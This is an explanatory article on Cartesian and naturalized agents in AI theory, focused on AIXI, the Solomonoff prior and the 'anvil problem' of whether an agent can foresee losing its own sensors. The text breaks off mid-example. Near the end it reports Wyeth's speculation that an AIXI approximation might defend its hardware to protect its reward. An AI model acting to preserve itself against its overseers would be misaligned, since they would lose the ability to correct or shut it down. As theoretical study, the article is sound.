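# Cartesian agents, naturalized reasoners and the destruction of an agent's own sensors

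## What are a Cartesian agent and a naturalized reasoner?

Theorists of artificial intelligence distinguish two kinds of agent by how they model themselves. A Cartesian agent, or dualist agent, considers only hypotheses in which its own perceiving and thinking happen outside the physical world it models. A naturalized reasoner models its perceptions and thoughts as processes in physical hardware, subject to the same laws as everything else. The two can agree about planets, tables and the weather but disagree about what happens to the agent when its own hardware breaks.

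The usual example is a robot with a camera and an anvil falling toward it. Either kind of agent can work out how fast the anvil is moving and what it will do to the casing, the lens and the circuit board. They can differ about the next percept, meaning whatever the agent receives at one time step, usually an observation together with a numerical reward. The naturalized reasoner can predict that there won't be one, because the camera and the board produce the images and the anvil will destroy both. The Cartesian agent may well predict another image, perhaps blackness, static or an ordinary view of the workshop floor, because it expects its experience to go on after the anvil has smashed its body. Rob Bensinger, a writer on the forum LessWrong, drew this contrast in *Bridge Collapse* (2014), though he said only that a Cartesian "might not worry" about the anvil.

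An agent that chooses actions by their predicted results will avoid an anvil only if it predicts a bad result, so the disagreement can affect behavior. Bensinger concluded that a Cartesian agent can avoid such hazards only where a programmer has foreseen them and trained or coded it to avoid the sights that usually precede them. A naturalized reasoner could work out the danger for itself. Whether Bensinger's conclusion is right depends a good deal on the details of one mathematical model.

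### Alice and Everett

Bensinger presents the model as a pair of Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a fixed list of rules. One machine, Alice, is the agent. The other, Everett, represents everything else that affects Alice's success. Each machine has an input tape, an output tape, and a private work tape on which it can write and reread symbols. The machines take turns. When Alice writes a bit on its output tape, the same bit appears on Everett's input tape. Everett computes for as long as it needs, then writes a bit that appears on Alice's input tape. Alice perceives by reading its input tape, thinks on its work tape, and can act only by writing on its output tape.

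Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist whose work most of this debate concerns, gives the formal version in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), where he calls it the "cybernetic agent model". The model is nearly symmetrical, since agent and environment are machines of the same type, but the reward breaks the symmetry. Each symbol that reaches the agent consists of an ordinary observation and a number, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of those numbers. Hutter lets rewards pass only from the environment to the agent because he expects that people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

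In Bensinger's worked example, Alice starts with just four ideas about what Everett might be doing and gives each a probability of 25%. She then sends a 1 and receives a 1.

| What Everett does | Reply to a 1 | Reply to a 0 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Always sends 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Copies Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses Alice's bit | 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

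Bayes' rule eliminates the two hypotheses that predicted a 0. The other two predicted the 1 with certainty and started with equal probabilities, so each now has probability 1/2.

Suppose now that Alice acts to receive 1s. It will send 1 forever, because both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in return. Sending a 0 would settle which of them is true, but Alice would have an even chance of losing a 1 and, by its own standard, nothing to gain. So it never finds out what Everett is.

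### The Solomonoff prior, AIXI and AIXItl

Four hypotheses make a feeble agent. An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possible worlds to which it can give any probability at all, and Alice will cope with more kinds of Everett as that space grows. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of induction from the 1960s, found a way to include every computable rule at once. Take a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as if they were a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of *n* bits is 2 to the power −*n*. The Solomonoff prior for a string *x* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *x*:

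$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine, ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program *p* in bits, and *x*\* means any output that starts with *x*. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short explanations start with more weight than long ones. If "always sends 1" took 5 bits and "copies Alice's bit" took 7, the shorter rule would start with four times the weight. After the same exchange of 1s, Alice would assign them 80% and 20% instead of 50% each.

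The case for the prior rests on a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. If a computable process generates the data, then the expected squared difference between the prior's prediction and the true probability, summed over all time steps, stays below a finite bound. The bound grows with the length of the shortest program that describes the process. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the difference must approach zero. The predictor needs no advance information about what kind of process it faces.

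Hutter joined this predictor to a rule for choosing actions, and introduced the result in 2000 in a 62-page report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called the agent AIXI. At every step AIXI considers all the programs that might be its environment and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. It weights the rest by their length, as Solomonoff did, and takes the first action of whichever plan has the highest expected total reward. In symbols, with *a* for actions, *e* for percepts, *r* for rewards and *m* for the last step the agent cares about, the action at step *k* is

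$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that would output this sequence of percepts given this sequence of actions. The bracket is the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backward from step *m* to the present. The sums average over the percepts that might arrive, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will choose the best available action at each later step.

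No computer, however fast, can run AIXI, because no algorithm computes its choices exactly. Hutter therefore also described a computable variant, AIXItl, with a limit *l* on program length and a limit *t* on how long each program may run per step. Each program is a candidate policy that must propose an action and estimate the reward it will earn. To avoid choosing a bad program that overestimates its reward, AIXItl first searches all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs within length *l* that are proven never to overestimate. At every step, it then runs all of these programs for time *t* and takes the action with the highest estimate.

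AIXItl is computable but impractical. Each step takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* operations, and for programs of 1,000 bits the second factor alone is above 10^300. It matters in this debate because if a complaint about AIXI also applies to AIXItl, uncomputability can't be the whole problem.

AIXI's uncomputability does affect its self-knowledge, though. Its hypothesis space contains the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behavior lies outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXIs that meet. Each one's true environment includes the other, so neither has its true environment among its hypotheses. For the same reason, an AIXI couldn't find an exact description of itself there.

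### What is Cartesian about the setup

René Descartes held that mind and body act on each other but that neither needs the other to exist. He wrote in 1641 that his mind was "entirely and truly distinct from my body, and may exist without it." Bensinger used the term "Cartesian" for any model or procedure that treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe, able to perceive physical processes and perhaps alter them, but never identical with one. The machine need not be conscious, since "experience" for an agent like Alice is just the string of symbols on its input tape.

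Alice fits the description because it and Everett can affect each other only by sending symbols over a fixed channel. In Hutter's version, the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment can't reach in and change what the agent is computing. An agent that took this picture to be true of itself would believe that its surroundings can't edit its program, make it halt, or affect it in any way except by sending it something to perceive. Bensinger's counterexample is a volcano, which destroys a robot that falls into it. People can also easily imagine a pill that erases memories, but Alice can't, because all its hypotheses are about which bit comes next. Each of its four hypotheses about Everett specifies a 0 or a 1 as the reply, so none of them can represent "Everett melts Alice".

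Bensinger suggests two repairs to this model. In the milder one, Alice still sends its bit, but Everett can then do anything, including writing on Alice's work tape or destroying Alice. The more thorough one replaces the two machines with one, making Alice a region of Everett that runs on the same laws as the rest.

A Cartesian agent can learn a lot about its own body. With a camera, it could find the computer that runs it, trace the cables, read the manual, and predict correctly that a falling anvil would crush the machine. But it has no hypothesis in which its thinking happens inside that computer. In the discussion under his essay, Bensinger described the Cartesian as accepting that mind and matter both exist, as separate parts of one world. The Cartesian wrongly assumes that no one could ever redescribe the mental part in physical terms.

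Bensinger also distinguished Cartesianism from the belief in one's own survival. Descartes thought the mind could outlast the body, and on Bensinger's reading AIXI has both problems. But an agent could draw a firm line between its thoughts and the world and still expect its thoughts to stop one day. The *anvil problem* is the narrower charge that an agent like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because it can't represent its own destruction. Showing that AIXI can represent an end to its percepts would refute that charge, but it wouldn't show that AIXI isn't a dualist.

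A naturalized reasoner, by contrast, has hypotheses that describe whole worlds in which the agent is, in Bensinger's phrase, "a fairly ordinary subprocess". Some parts of that world are its sensors, some are its motors, and others do its reasoning. It needs bridge hypotheses to tell which parts are which. These are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to which of its percepts or thoughts. It doesn't need a complete description of itself. A robot with one sensor on its left side and one motor on its right could learn that damage on the left affects what it sees and damage on the right affects what it can do, which is already more than Alice can learn.

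Bensinger uses TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, to show that an agent can draw too few distinctions between kinds of thing as well as too many. TALE-SPIN handled falling by treating gravity as a character who carries others from place to place. When an ant in one of its stories fell into a river, gravity had to be in the river too. The ant had a friend nearby to pull him out, but gravity had no friends and couldn't swim, so the program reported that gravity drowned. A naturalized reasoner should still distinguish its data from its theories about the data. Unlike Alice, it treats both as the activity of physical parts and has beliefs about which parts those are.

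### How the anvil entered the debate

Hutter wrote about the death of robots before anyone used the example of an anvil. His 2003 paper has a passage on "mortal embodied agents", in which a robot works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good. Hutter worried that the robot would have too little time to learn to recharge itself. He wrote that its death results "in zero reward from then on", so in the mathematics the robot keeps receiving rewards of zero after it has stopped.

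The anvil example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It appeared in a comment under his blog post "Qualitatively Confused", which Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* dates to 15 March 2008. Another commenter had said that with enough computing time one could build a working AI out of AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that people often say this but it isn't true. His first objection was that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He wrote that they would do it to test some hypothesis under which doing so should be rewarded, since neither could conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computations. He made the argument informally, without a proof.

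Later writers gave the remark a name and a milder form. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox discussed it in a 2012 book chapter, and Fox's entry describes the problem as AIXI's indifference, saying it "would not care if an anvil was about to drop on its head". The entry traces this to the formula's built-in assumption that AIXI will keep choosing the best action at every step up to its horizon, even if something has predictably destroyed the machine by then. Not caring about an anvil is a weaker failing than reaching for one, and Bensinger's 2014 wording, "might not worry", is weaker still. People on both sides have often treated the three as the same claim.

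Bensinger developed the remark into an argument in his essays of 2014. The first, *Bridge Collapse*, mostly discussed toy machines like Alice. He then criticized AIXI directly, and wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who tries one patch after another. He gave the name "naturalized induction" to the task of finding a replacement for Solomonoff's method whose hypotheses include the reasoner as a physical thing. He said plainly that this was an open problem, and that no one had yet worked out how bridge hypotheses should function even in principle.

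In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at MIRI, discuss the problem more broadly by comparing two characters, Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is "playing real life". Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good theory of Alexei. Emmy has no controller, and she is smaller than the world she has to understand. She can examine and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant know of no comparable theory for her. They list naturalized induction among the missing pieces, along with other puzzles such as how an agent should reason about actions it already knows it won't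 take.

Their term "embedded" is easy to confuse with Bensinger's "naturalized". An embedded agent is physically part of the environment it acts on, as every possible robot is. Whether it is naturalized depends on what it can believe about being part of that environment. A machine running an approximation of AIXI would be as embedded as Emmy but would reason like Alexei, and the anvil problem concerns this mismatch between an agent's physical situation and its reasoning.

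Hutter accepts the label. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", in the sense that its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. They also use the video game comparison, but they treat the consequences of the label more cautiously. They describe AIXI's failures as an embedded agent as "commonly asserted", and seventeen years after Yudkowsky's comment they were still trying to state those failures precisely enough to prove them.

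## Why might a Cartesian agent fail to foresee the loss of its sensors?

Bensinger makes three arguments against AIXI, and any of them could fail without the others. The first is that the form of AIXI's hypotheses seems to leave no way to represent an end to perception. The second is that even if AIXI could have hypotheses about such an end, it would always find them too improbable to matter. The third starts from AIXI's absence from its own hypothesis space.

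### The fixed bridge axiom

Any agent that learns through sensors needs some rule linking what happens in the world to what it perceives. AIXI's rule is very simple. When the environment program prints *n*, the agent perceives *n*. Bensinger states it for Alice as a pair of equivalences, with a printed 0 matching a perceived 0 and a printed 1 matching a perceived 1. He calls this a bridge axiom rather than a bridge hypothesis because no evidence can change it. AIXI can learn a great deal about which program is running, but it can't consider a different link between the program and its percepts. In an example from *The Problem with AIXI*, a program prints a 4 and AIXI perceives a 4. AIXI can't consider whether its perception of the 4 might be identical to a particular string of bits inside that program, such as the state of a chip that an anvil could flatten.

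A robot whose hypotheses all have the form "the environment prints *n*, so I perceive *n*" must predict some *n* even for the moment after an anvil destroys its sensors. It can't predict that it will perceive nothing. Predicting blackness doesn't avoid the problem, because a black image is still something the robot sees.

This is true of Alice, whose four hypotheses print a bit on every turn, but not of AIXI. Some programs in Solomonoff's collection print for a while and then compute forever without printing again. Because the axiom links printing to perceiving, such a program gives the agent nothing to perceive once it stops printing. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, pointed out in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI* that standard AIXI does consider histories that end, even if none of its programs has a halt instruction. Some theorists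 interpret the probability lost in this way, called the semimeasure loss, as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide.

Bensinger told a commenter that even a program that halts doesn't really predict what a world without AIXI would look like. It comes closer to predicting that everything ends, including AIXI. A naturalized reasoner can describe a world that continues without it, such as the workshop the next morning with a crushed robot on the floor.

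The commenter, a statistician writing as Cyan, thought this confused an agent's predictions with its hypotheses. AIXI predicts only what will appear on its input tape, but the programs behind those predictions can model whole universes, including times and places with no robot in them. The silent programs support Cyan's point. One of them might simulate the workshop, print whatever signal the camera's wire carries, and keep simulating the workshop after the wire goes dead without ever printing again. Such a program describes a world that continues after the agent's percepts end, but nothing in it marks the crushed machine as the agent.

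### The reply about black percepts

Bensinger published anonymous comments on his essays from three AIXI researchers, one of whom thought the absence of percepts was a distraction. This researcher imagined AIXI running on some fantastic chip in a robot, with a second chip that receives rewards by radio, and saw no real distinction between getting no more observations and getting the observation "black" forever, together with a fixed reward that might be the worst possible or perhaps neutral. AIXI considers every computable option, including these. A commenter called V_V had already made a similar suggestion under *Bridge Collapse*, that an agent can take "destroys me" to mean that it permanently loses the ability to gain reward.

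An agent that ranks actions only by expected total reward has no basis for preferring a future with no percepts to one in which every percept carries zero reward, or vice versa. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and each reward lies between 0 and 1. It adds nothing to its total whether its percepts stop now or it receives 100 black images, each with a reward of 0.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for any environment in which percepts may stop. They built a second environment, identical except that the agent enters a permanent state with a reward of 0 wherever the percepts would have stopped. Every policy has the same expected value in both environments. They concluded that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it.

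The theorem also shows where the specialist was imprecise. Silence is equivalent to a reward of 0, which is the worst possible outcome only if the other rewards are positive, and is the best if rewards run from −1 to 0.

The equivalence also holds only for agents that maximize reward. Suppose engineers want a machine that cares about the state of a dam, whether or not it can see the dam. If this machine expects endless blackness after an accident, it expects to be blind, but it may still expect its commands to open the floodgates. *The Problem with AIXI* raises a similar worry, that an agent that valued its effects on the world might believe it could go on having them by some other route after losing its body, perhaps even more easily. A machine that expects only to be blind may not take the precautions it would take if it expected to be gone, such as arranging for someone else to look after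 the dam.

But AIXI maximizes reward, so the reply answers the argument from the bridge axiom as it applies to AIXI's choices. A hypothesis of endless, worthless blackness could make AIXI avoid the same anvils as a hypothesis of nothingness, provided AIXI finds that blackness probable.

### The price of an ending

Xia, the defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, proposes adding death to the hypothesis space by hand. The programs could write 2 as well as 0 and 1, with 2 standing for death, and AIXI would discard any program that prints something else after a 2. Or the designers could allow programs that halt. Bensinger agrees that both changes are easy to define, but he objects that the Solomonoff prior gives longer programs lower probability, and a program with an ending needs extra bits to specify that ending.

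Take a program *p* that has correctly predicted everything the robot has seen and that will go on producing ordinary images after the anvil lands. Make a second program, *p′*, by adding a clause to the effect of "halt when the anvil reaches the camera". If the clause takes 20 bits, the odds on *p′* against *p* are

$$\frac{2^{-(\ell(p)+20)}}{2^{-\ell(p)}}=2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only when they disagree about it, and these two agree about every percept before the anvil lands. At each step Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1. After a year of percepts, or a century of them, the odds are still one in a million.

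An agent can learn a hypothesis that it first considers very unlikely. A clause meaning "a bell rings when the anvil lands" might also add 20 bits to a program, but if an anvil lands and a bell rings, that single observation rules out the program that predicted silence and leaves the one that predicted the bell. The agent can never confirm the halting clause this way, because if the clause is false, the next percept refutes it, and if it is true, there is no next percept and no agent left to update.

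Martin and colleagues give an example with two actions, one always safe and the other a jump off a cliff that means certain death. Their AIXI never jumps. It keeps receiving the same harmless percept, and its relative confidence in the deadly environment and a safe counterpart stays where the prior set it. Here this helps the agent, because its prior included the possibility that the cliff is deadly and it never discounts that possibility.

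So a lot depends on the prior, and the figure of 20 bits depends on which universal machine runs the program. A clause that takes 20 bits on one machine might take 3 on another, which would put the odds at one in eight. Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for any choice of machine because enough data will outweigh a fixed handicap in bits, but no data can arrive to outweigh this one. Designers could therefore make AIXI wary of endings by choosing a machine on which endings take few bits to describe, but the wariness would come from their choice, not from anything AIXI learned.

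Another answer, from Xia, is that a Solomonoff predictor can expect an endless run of zeros without ever having seen one. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading guesses should be a program that continues with 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on forever. Bensinger first replies that the step from 2 to 0 is too mild to stand for death, and that a real ending would be more like following 6, 4, 2 with the word PINEAPPLE. Xia says that the zeros are enough, and Bensinger concedes the point but doubts that it will help AIXI at the edge of a cliff. By then AIXI's history will be long and messy, unlike a countdown. Every run of 0s in it will have given way to a 1, and every punishment will have stopped. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a strangely painful morning with a toaster and must now decide how likely it is that making toast will end the universe.

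The toaster comparison is persuasive only if AIXI's best explanation of its history is a pattern in its percepts. If its best explanation is a world that contains cameras and anvils, that explanation may not need a separate rule to predict that the percepts will end when an anvil destroys the camera.

### A program that reads a wire

Bensinger made a stronger claim that can't be right as a general rule. He wrote that any hypothesis on which the data go null will be more complex than some other hypothesis that matches it up to that point and then outputs garbage. But if the record so far consists entirely of zeros, "print 0 forever" is about as short as a program can be, while a program that switches to garbage has to specify when to switch and what to print. A hypothesis that predicts null data can therefore be simpler than one that predicts garbage, and the question is whether this holds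 for a robot with a rich sensory history.

Cyan argued that AIXI would predict a dead signal once its camera was destroyed. After long experience of a physical world, the kind of program that dominates AIXI's beliefs would contain some laws of physics, a starting state, a rule for feeding in the agent's actions, and a rule for reading out its percepts. The readout rule picks one wire in the simulated world and prints the signal it carries. When a simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the wire loses its voltage and the same rule prints 0, 0, 0, with no special clause about death. To predict a view of the workshop instead, the program would need an exception that stops reading the wire and generates images some other way. If that exception adds 20 bits to the program, the earlier odds reverse, and the dead signal is about a million times as probable as the view.

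A commenter, itaibn0, objected that every program to which AIXI gives serious weight already has to treat one piece of the universe as special, namely the piece that matches AIXI's inputs and actions. This is true, but it applies equally to the program that predicts a dead signal and the one that predicts a view of the workshop. Both need code to locate the wire, but only the second needs additional code to exempt the wire from physics.

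This argument is stronger than Bensinger's general rule, but it doesn't settle what AIXI would expect, because there are many ways to pick out a wire. One readout rule might follow the copper, and so output zeros once the copper is dead. Another might read the charge at a fixed spot inside the casing. After the impact that spot holds iron, so the program would print garbage. A third might track a component that no longer exists, and hang. These rules all give the same output while the hardware is intact. The prior favors the shortest, but neither Bensinger nor his critics worked out which rule that would be for a realistic robot.

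Some experiments would help. If someone unplugs the camera for a minute and the robot records only zeros, it can discard every rule that predicted something else.

Switching off the computer that runs the agent is different, because the agent records nothing while it is off. If the computer is off overnight, the last percept of the evening comes directly before the first percept of the morning. A commenter called Armok_GoB suggested teaching AIXI to think of this as time skipping forward until the voltage returns. A program built on that idea would keep simulating the world during an outage and print again only when the machine came back on. It would fit a history of ordinary outages perfectly, and the agent could have come to favor it because of those harmless power cuts. After the anvil destroyed the machine, the program would never print again, so it would end the agent's percepts without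 any halting clause.

Even a correct prediction of a dead wire might not protect the robot. AIXI maximizes the reward it receives, and the value a dead wire represents depends on how the hardware encodes rewards. If 0 volts encodes a reward of 0 and all other rewards are positive, the robot has good reason to avoid anvils. But if 0 volts encodes the highest reward, an AIXI that predicts physics accurately would seek out an anvil.

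The extra-bits argument therefore leaves AIXI with a blind spot, though a smaller one than Bensinger described. Ordinary physics can lead AIXI to expect its signal to fail. But AIXI can't use its own destruction to check which readout rule is correct, and the rules that imply the failure make the same predictions as many that don't about everything AIXI observes before then.

### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

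Bensinger also argues that AIXI could never recognize the thing under the anvil as itself, because AIXI is not in its own hypothesis space. He says AIXItl is missing from its own hypothesis space too, because it is too big for a space of small programs.

AIXItl is missing from its own candidate programs because it takes too long to run. It needs far longer for each step than it allows any candidate, so it could never finish running a copy of itself as one of them. Program length isn't the obstacle, because AIXItl's instructions consist only of a fixed procedure and a few limits, and a limit of 1,000 takes just ten bits to write down.

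It isn't obvious why the robot should need a perfect self-model. Someone who doesn't know what a computer was computing can still predict that it will send no signals once it is flattened. Xia points out that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. The anonymous specialist suspected that complete self-understanding is impossible for any agent, including humans, and said that an agent needs to understand how its observations and rewards depend on its actions. Bensinger allows a naturalized reasoner to manage with a rough self-model, so he can't fault AIXI for lacking a perfect one.

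The omission does make it harder for an agent to learn about itself from what happens to similar agents. Bensinger can see other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs and conclude something about himself, because he regards himself as one mind among many similar ones. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he argues that an AIXI that met its physical twin couldn't apply what it learned about the twin's computations directly to its own.

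A reader called matheist wondered whether the machines might learn to foresee the loss of their sensors by ordinary induction. A first suggestion, involving twin machines, met the objection that when one twin is destroyed, the other's input doesn't stop. The survivor just gets another percept. So matheist proposed putting several AIXItls in a room with cameras and mirrors, and giving each a jack through which it could read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, the shortest program that accounted for all this data might be one that computed every machine in the room in the same way, including the observer. Then someone drops an anvil on one machine, and the rest plug in and read the garbage that comes out. They would now have a reason to avoid anvils without having been destroyed themselves.

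This is a thought experiment, and matheist claimed only that the outcome was plausible. The time limit would force each machine to use a crude model of its neighbors, but that may be enough for it to learn that machines of this kind stop reporting when something crushes them.

Theorists also know how to close the gap in the hypothesis space, at least in principle. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on embeddedness failures, describe a version of AIXI that researchers at MIRI built by adding machines with access to a "reflective oracle" to the hypothesis class. The enlarged class is as hard to compute as the agent, so it can include environments that contain such an agent. But the agent's percepts are still the outputs of some hypothesized machine, so closing the gap doesn't replace the bridge axiom with anything more flexible.

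### Three claims about the anvil

Someone who says that AIXI has an anvil problem might mean that it can't represent its own destruction, that it gives its destruction too little probability, or that it will destroy itself. The arguments above apply very differently to these three claims.

Yudkowsky originally remarked that AIXI would destroy itself because it can't conceive of certain events. This explanation fails if the event is an end to its percepts, because AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output and programs that predict endless black images with no reward, which have the same effect on its choices. But Yudkowsky specifically referred to events that change the structure of AIXI's own computations. That case is harder, because a damaged agent may keep receiving percepts while choosing its actions badly. Bensinger's dialogue says that death is the one thing AIXI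 will implicitly know can't happen. In the discussion below it, he was more moderate about the naturalistic reasoners that AIXI can simulate, writing that those hypotheses aren't missing but don't look likely to get a reasonable prior probability.

The claim most worth arguing about is that the agent assigns too little probability to losing its sensors, which needs a standard for what counts as too little. On one view, AIXI is no worse off than a toddler in this respect. The specialist said that any learner, human or not, might fail to know that an anvil is dangerous before dropping one on itself. V_V said that learning where a single mistake can be permanent is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, that the early papers on AIXI had assumed it away, and that there is probably no general solution without prior knowledge or supervision.

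Bensinger answered that a toddler and a Cartesian agent can make the same mistake for different reasons. The toddler hasn't seen enough and will correct the mistake with more data. The Cartesian agent starts with a bad prior, so it might still make the mistake after seeing everything.

A fair test would let AIXI watch anvils crush a thousand cameras and computers, and let it trace its own cables back to a computer of the same make. Bensinger is right about AIXI's prior if it still expects to see the workshop after an anvil hits its own hardware, but if it expects a dead signal, it had only lacked data. He wrote that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. The argument about the wire gives some reason to think that AIXI would expect a dead signal, but doesn't prove it, because the result depends on the universal machine and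 on which readout rules have short programs on that machine.

Expecting to be fine after an anvil lands on its head gives AIXI no particular reason to drop one, so this false belief alone doesn't show that AIXI will destroy itself. A commenter called Houshalter wrote that AIXI "doesn't necessarily drop an anvil" on its head and just doesn't believe that its input can stop. In Yudkowsky's version of the claim, AIXI would drop the anvil to test a hypothesis that doing so brings a reward.

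Some invented numbers show how strong that motive would have to be. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and expects a reward of 0.5 at each, for a total of 50. Dropping the anvil uses up one step and earns nothing. AIXI gives a probability *q* to the hypothesis that the anvil raises its reward to 1 at every later step, and otherwise expects things to go on as before. It will drop the anvil if

$$49.5\,(1-q)+99\,q>50$$

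which means if *q* is above about 1%. Now let it also give a 10% probability to receiving zeros forever after the impact. The threshold for *q* rises to about 11%. An agent that is blind to its own end is therefore easier to tempt, but something still has to tempt it.

The hypothesis of a hidden reward is an added clause too, and at 20 bits its probability is roughly one in a million, far below 1%. Over 100 steps, AIXI would leave the anvil alone. But the threshold falls as the horizon grows. With more than about a million steps left (twelve days at one step per second), even a one-in-a-million chance is worth giving up half a unit of reward. Yudkowsky said only that AIXI would drop the anvil eventually, and these assumptions lend his claim some support. But if a clause on which the anvil permanently cuts the reward to 0 also takes 20 bits, the two hypotheses cancel out and AIXI keeps its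 half unit. Whether it drops the anvil therefore depends on which of these two very improbable hypotheses has the shorter program on its universal machine.

Nobody has done that calculation for a real machine and a real history. Wyeth says he has never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He thinks we can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it would destroy itself. He expects an approximation of AIXI to form many accurate beliefs about its hardware. It might even conclude that the hardware is running a program that pursues the same reward it does, and defend the hardware for that reason. Wyeth also grants that AIXI's picture of itself is philosophically mistaken, and that it is reasonable to expect defective behavior from an agent with a mistaken picture.

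Wyeth's work with Hutter gives an idea of how hard a proof would be. They studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions with the same kind of prior it uses for percepts. People had usually assumed that this variant fails. Wyeth and Hutter proved that its predictor can fail in an environment that only copies the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to expect the copy reliably. But an adversary has to choose those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence through its own choices.

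## Does AIXI's mathematics already contain a probability of death?

AIXI's probabilities for its next percept add up to less than 1. Suppose four programs of equal length fit everything the agent has seen, so each has a weight of 1/4. Two of them will print a 0 next, one will print a 1, and the fourth has entered an endless loop and will never print again. AIXI then gives a probability of 1/2 to a 0 and 1/4 to a 1, and the remaining 1/4 goes to no percept at all. These probabilities form a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that its values may add up to less than 1.

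Designers can't close the gap by keeping only the programs that print forever, because no algorithm can identify them. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be stuck or about to print. Anyone who approximates AIXI's beliefs has to run all the programs side by side and credit a program's weight to a percept when the program prints that percept. The weight of programs that never print again is never credited to any further percept. Wyeth and Hutter conclude in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a universal predictor has to include the defective hypotheses along with the sound ones.

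For years theorists treated the gap as a technicality. In 2016 Martin and colleagues proposed reading it as AIXI's own estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For a hypothesis *ν*, a history *h* and an action *a*, they define the semimeasure loss as

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over every percept *e* that might come next. In the example with four programs, the loss is 1 − (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/4. A single hypothesis can have a loss too. If a world gives the agent a 10% chance of dying at each step, the probabilities of all the percepts in that world add up to 90%. AIXI's overall loss is the average of its hypotheses' losses, weighted by how much it currently believes each one.

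The case for calling this death comes from how Hutter defines an agent. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, and every history after the start must end with a percept. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues define death as this end to both percepts and actions. Their definition can fit any schedule of risks, such as 1% per step in summer and 5% in winter, because some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

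### Death as a permanent reward of zero

The theorem that silence is equivalent to endless percepts with a reward of 0 has a short proof. The second environment, or twin, keeps the old probability of every ordinary percept and assigns the missing probability to one extra percept, the "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats forever, so the twin's probabilities add up to 1.

An agent's expected total reward is a sum over possible futures, with each reward multiplied by its probability. The twin's sum contains every term of the original sum, plus new terms for futures in which the agent has died. Each new term is a probability multiplied by 0, so the totals are equal. If a percept worth 0.5 arrives with a probability of 90%, that step contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in the original world and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 in the twin.

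This proof depends on how rewards are added up, and the original definition of AIXI adds them up differently. Jan Leike and Hutter had compared two definitions a year earlier, in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). The older, "iterative" definition counts a reward only if it belongs to a timeline that never ends, while the "recursive" definition counts every reward the agent receives. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then no more, in a world that goes on forever. An agent that maximizes its expected reward chooses the first action. Iterative AIXI chooses the second, because it doesn't count the reward of 1 in a timeline that ends.

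Hutter's formula with a fixed last step *m* has the same peculiarity, because its final sum covers only programs that produce every percept up to step *m*. If an agent has 100 steps left but is certain to die by step 60 whatever it does, every plan is worth 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer 60 good steps to 60 bad ones.

The two definitions agree whenever the world is certain to continue. Martin and colleagues use the recursive one, under which a dying agent keeps the reward it has already earned and gets 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter favored it mainly because it makes near-optimal choices easier to compute, and they declined to enter the philosophical debate about whether a world can end. So AIXI values death at 0 only after a repair, a sensible one made fifteen years after Hutter introduced the agent.

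### Lowering every reward by 1

The value of 0 for death has a strange consequence. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 at every step, and the agent discounts by 0.9, so that a reward counts for nine-tenths as much with each step of delay. The safe action is worth

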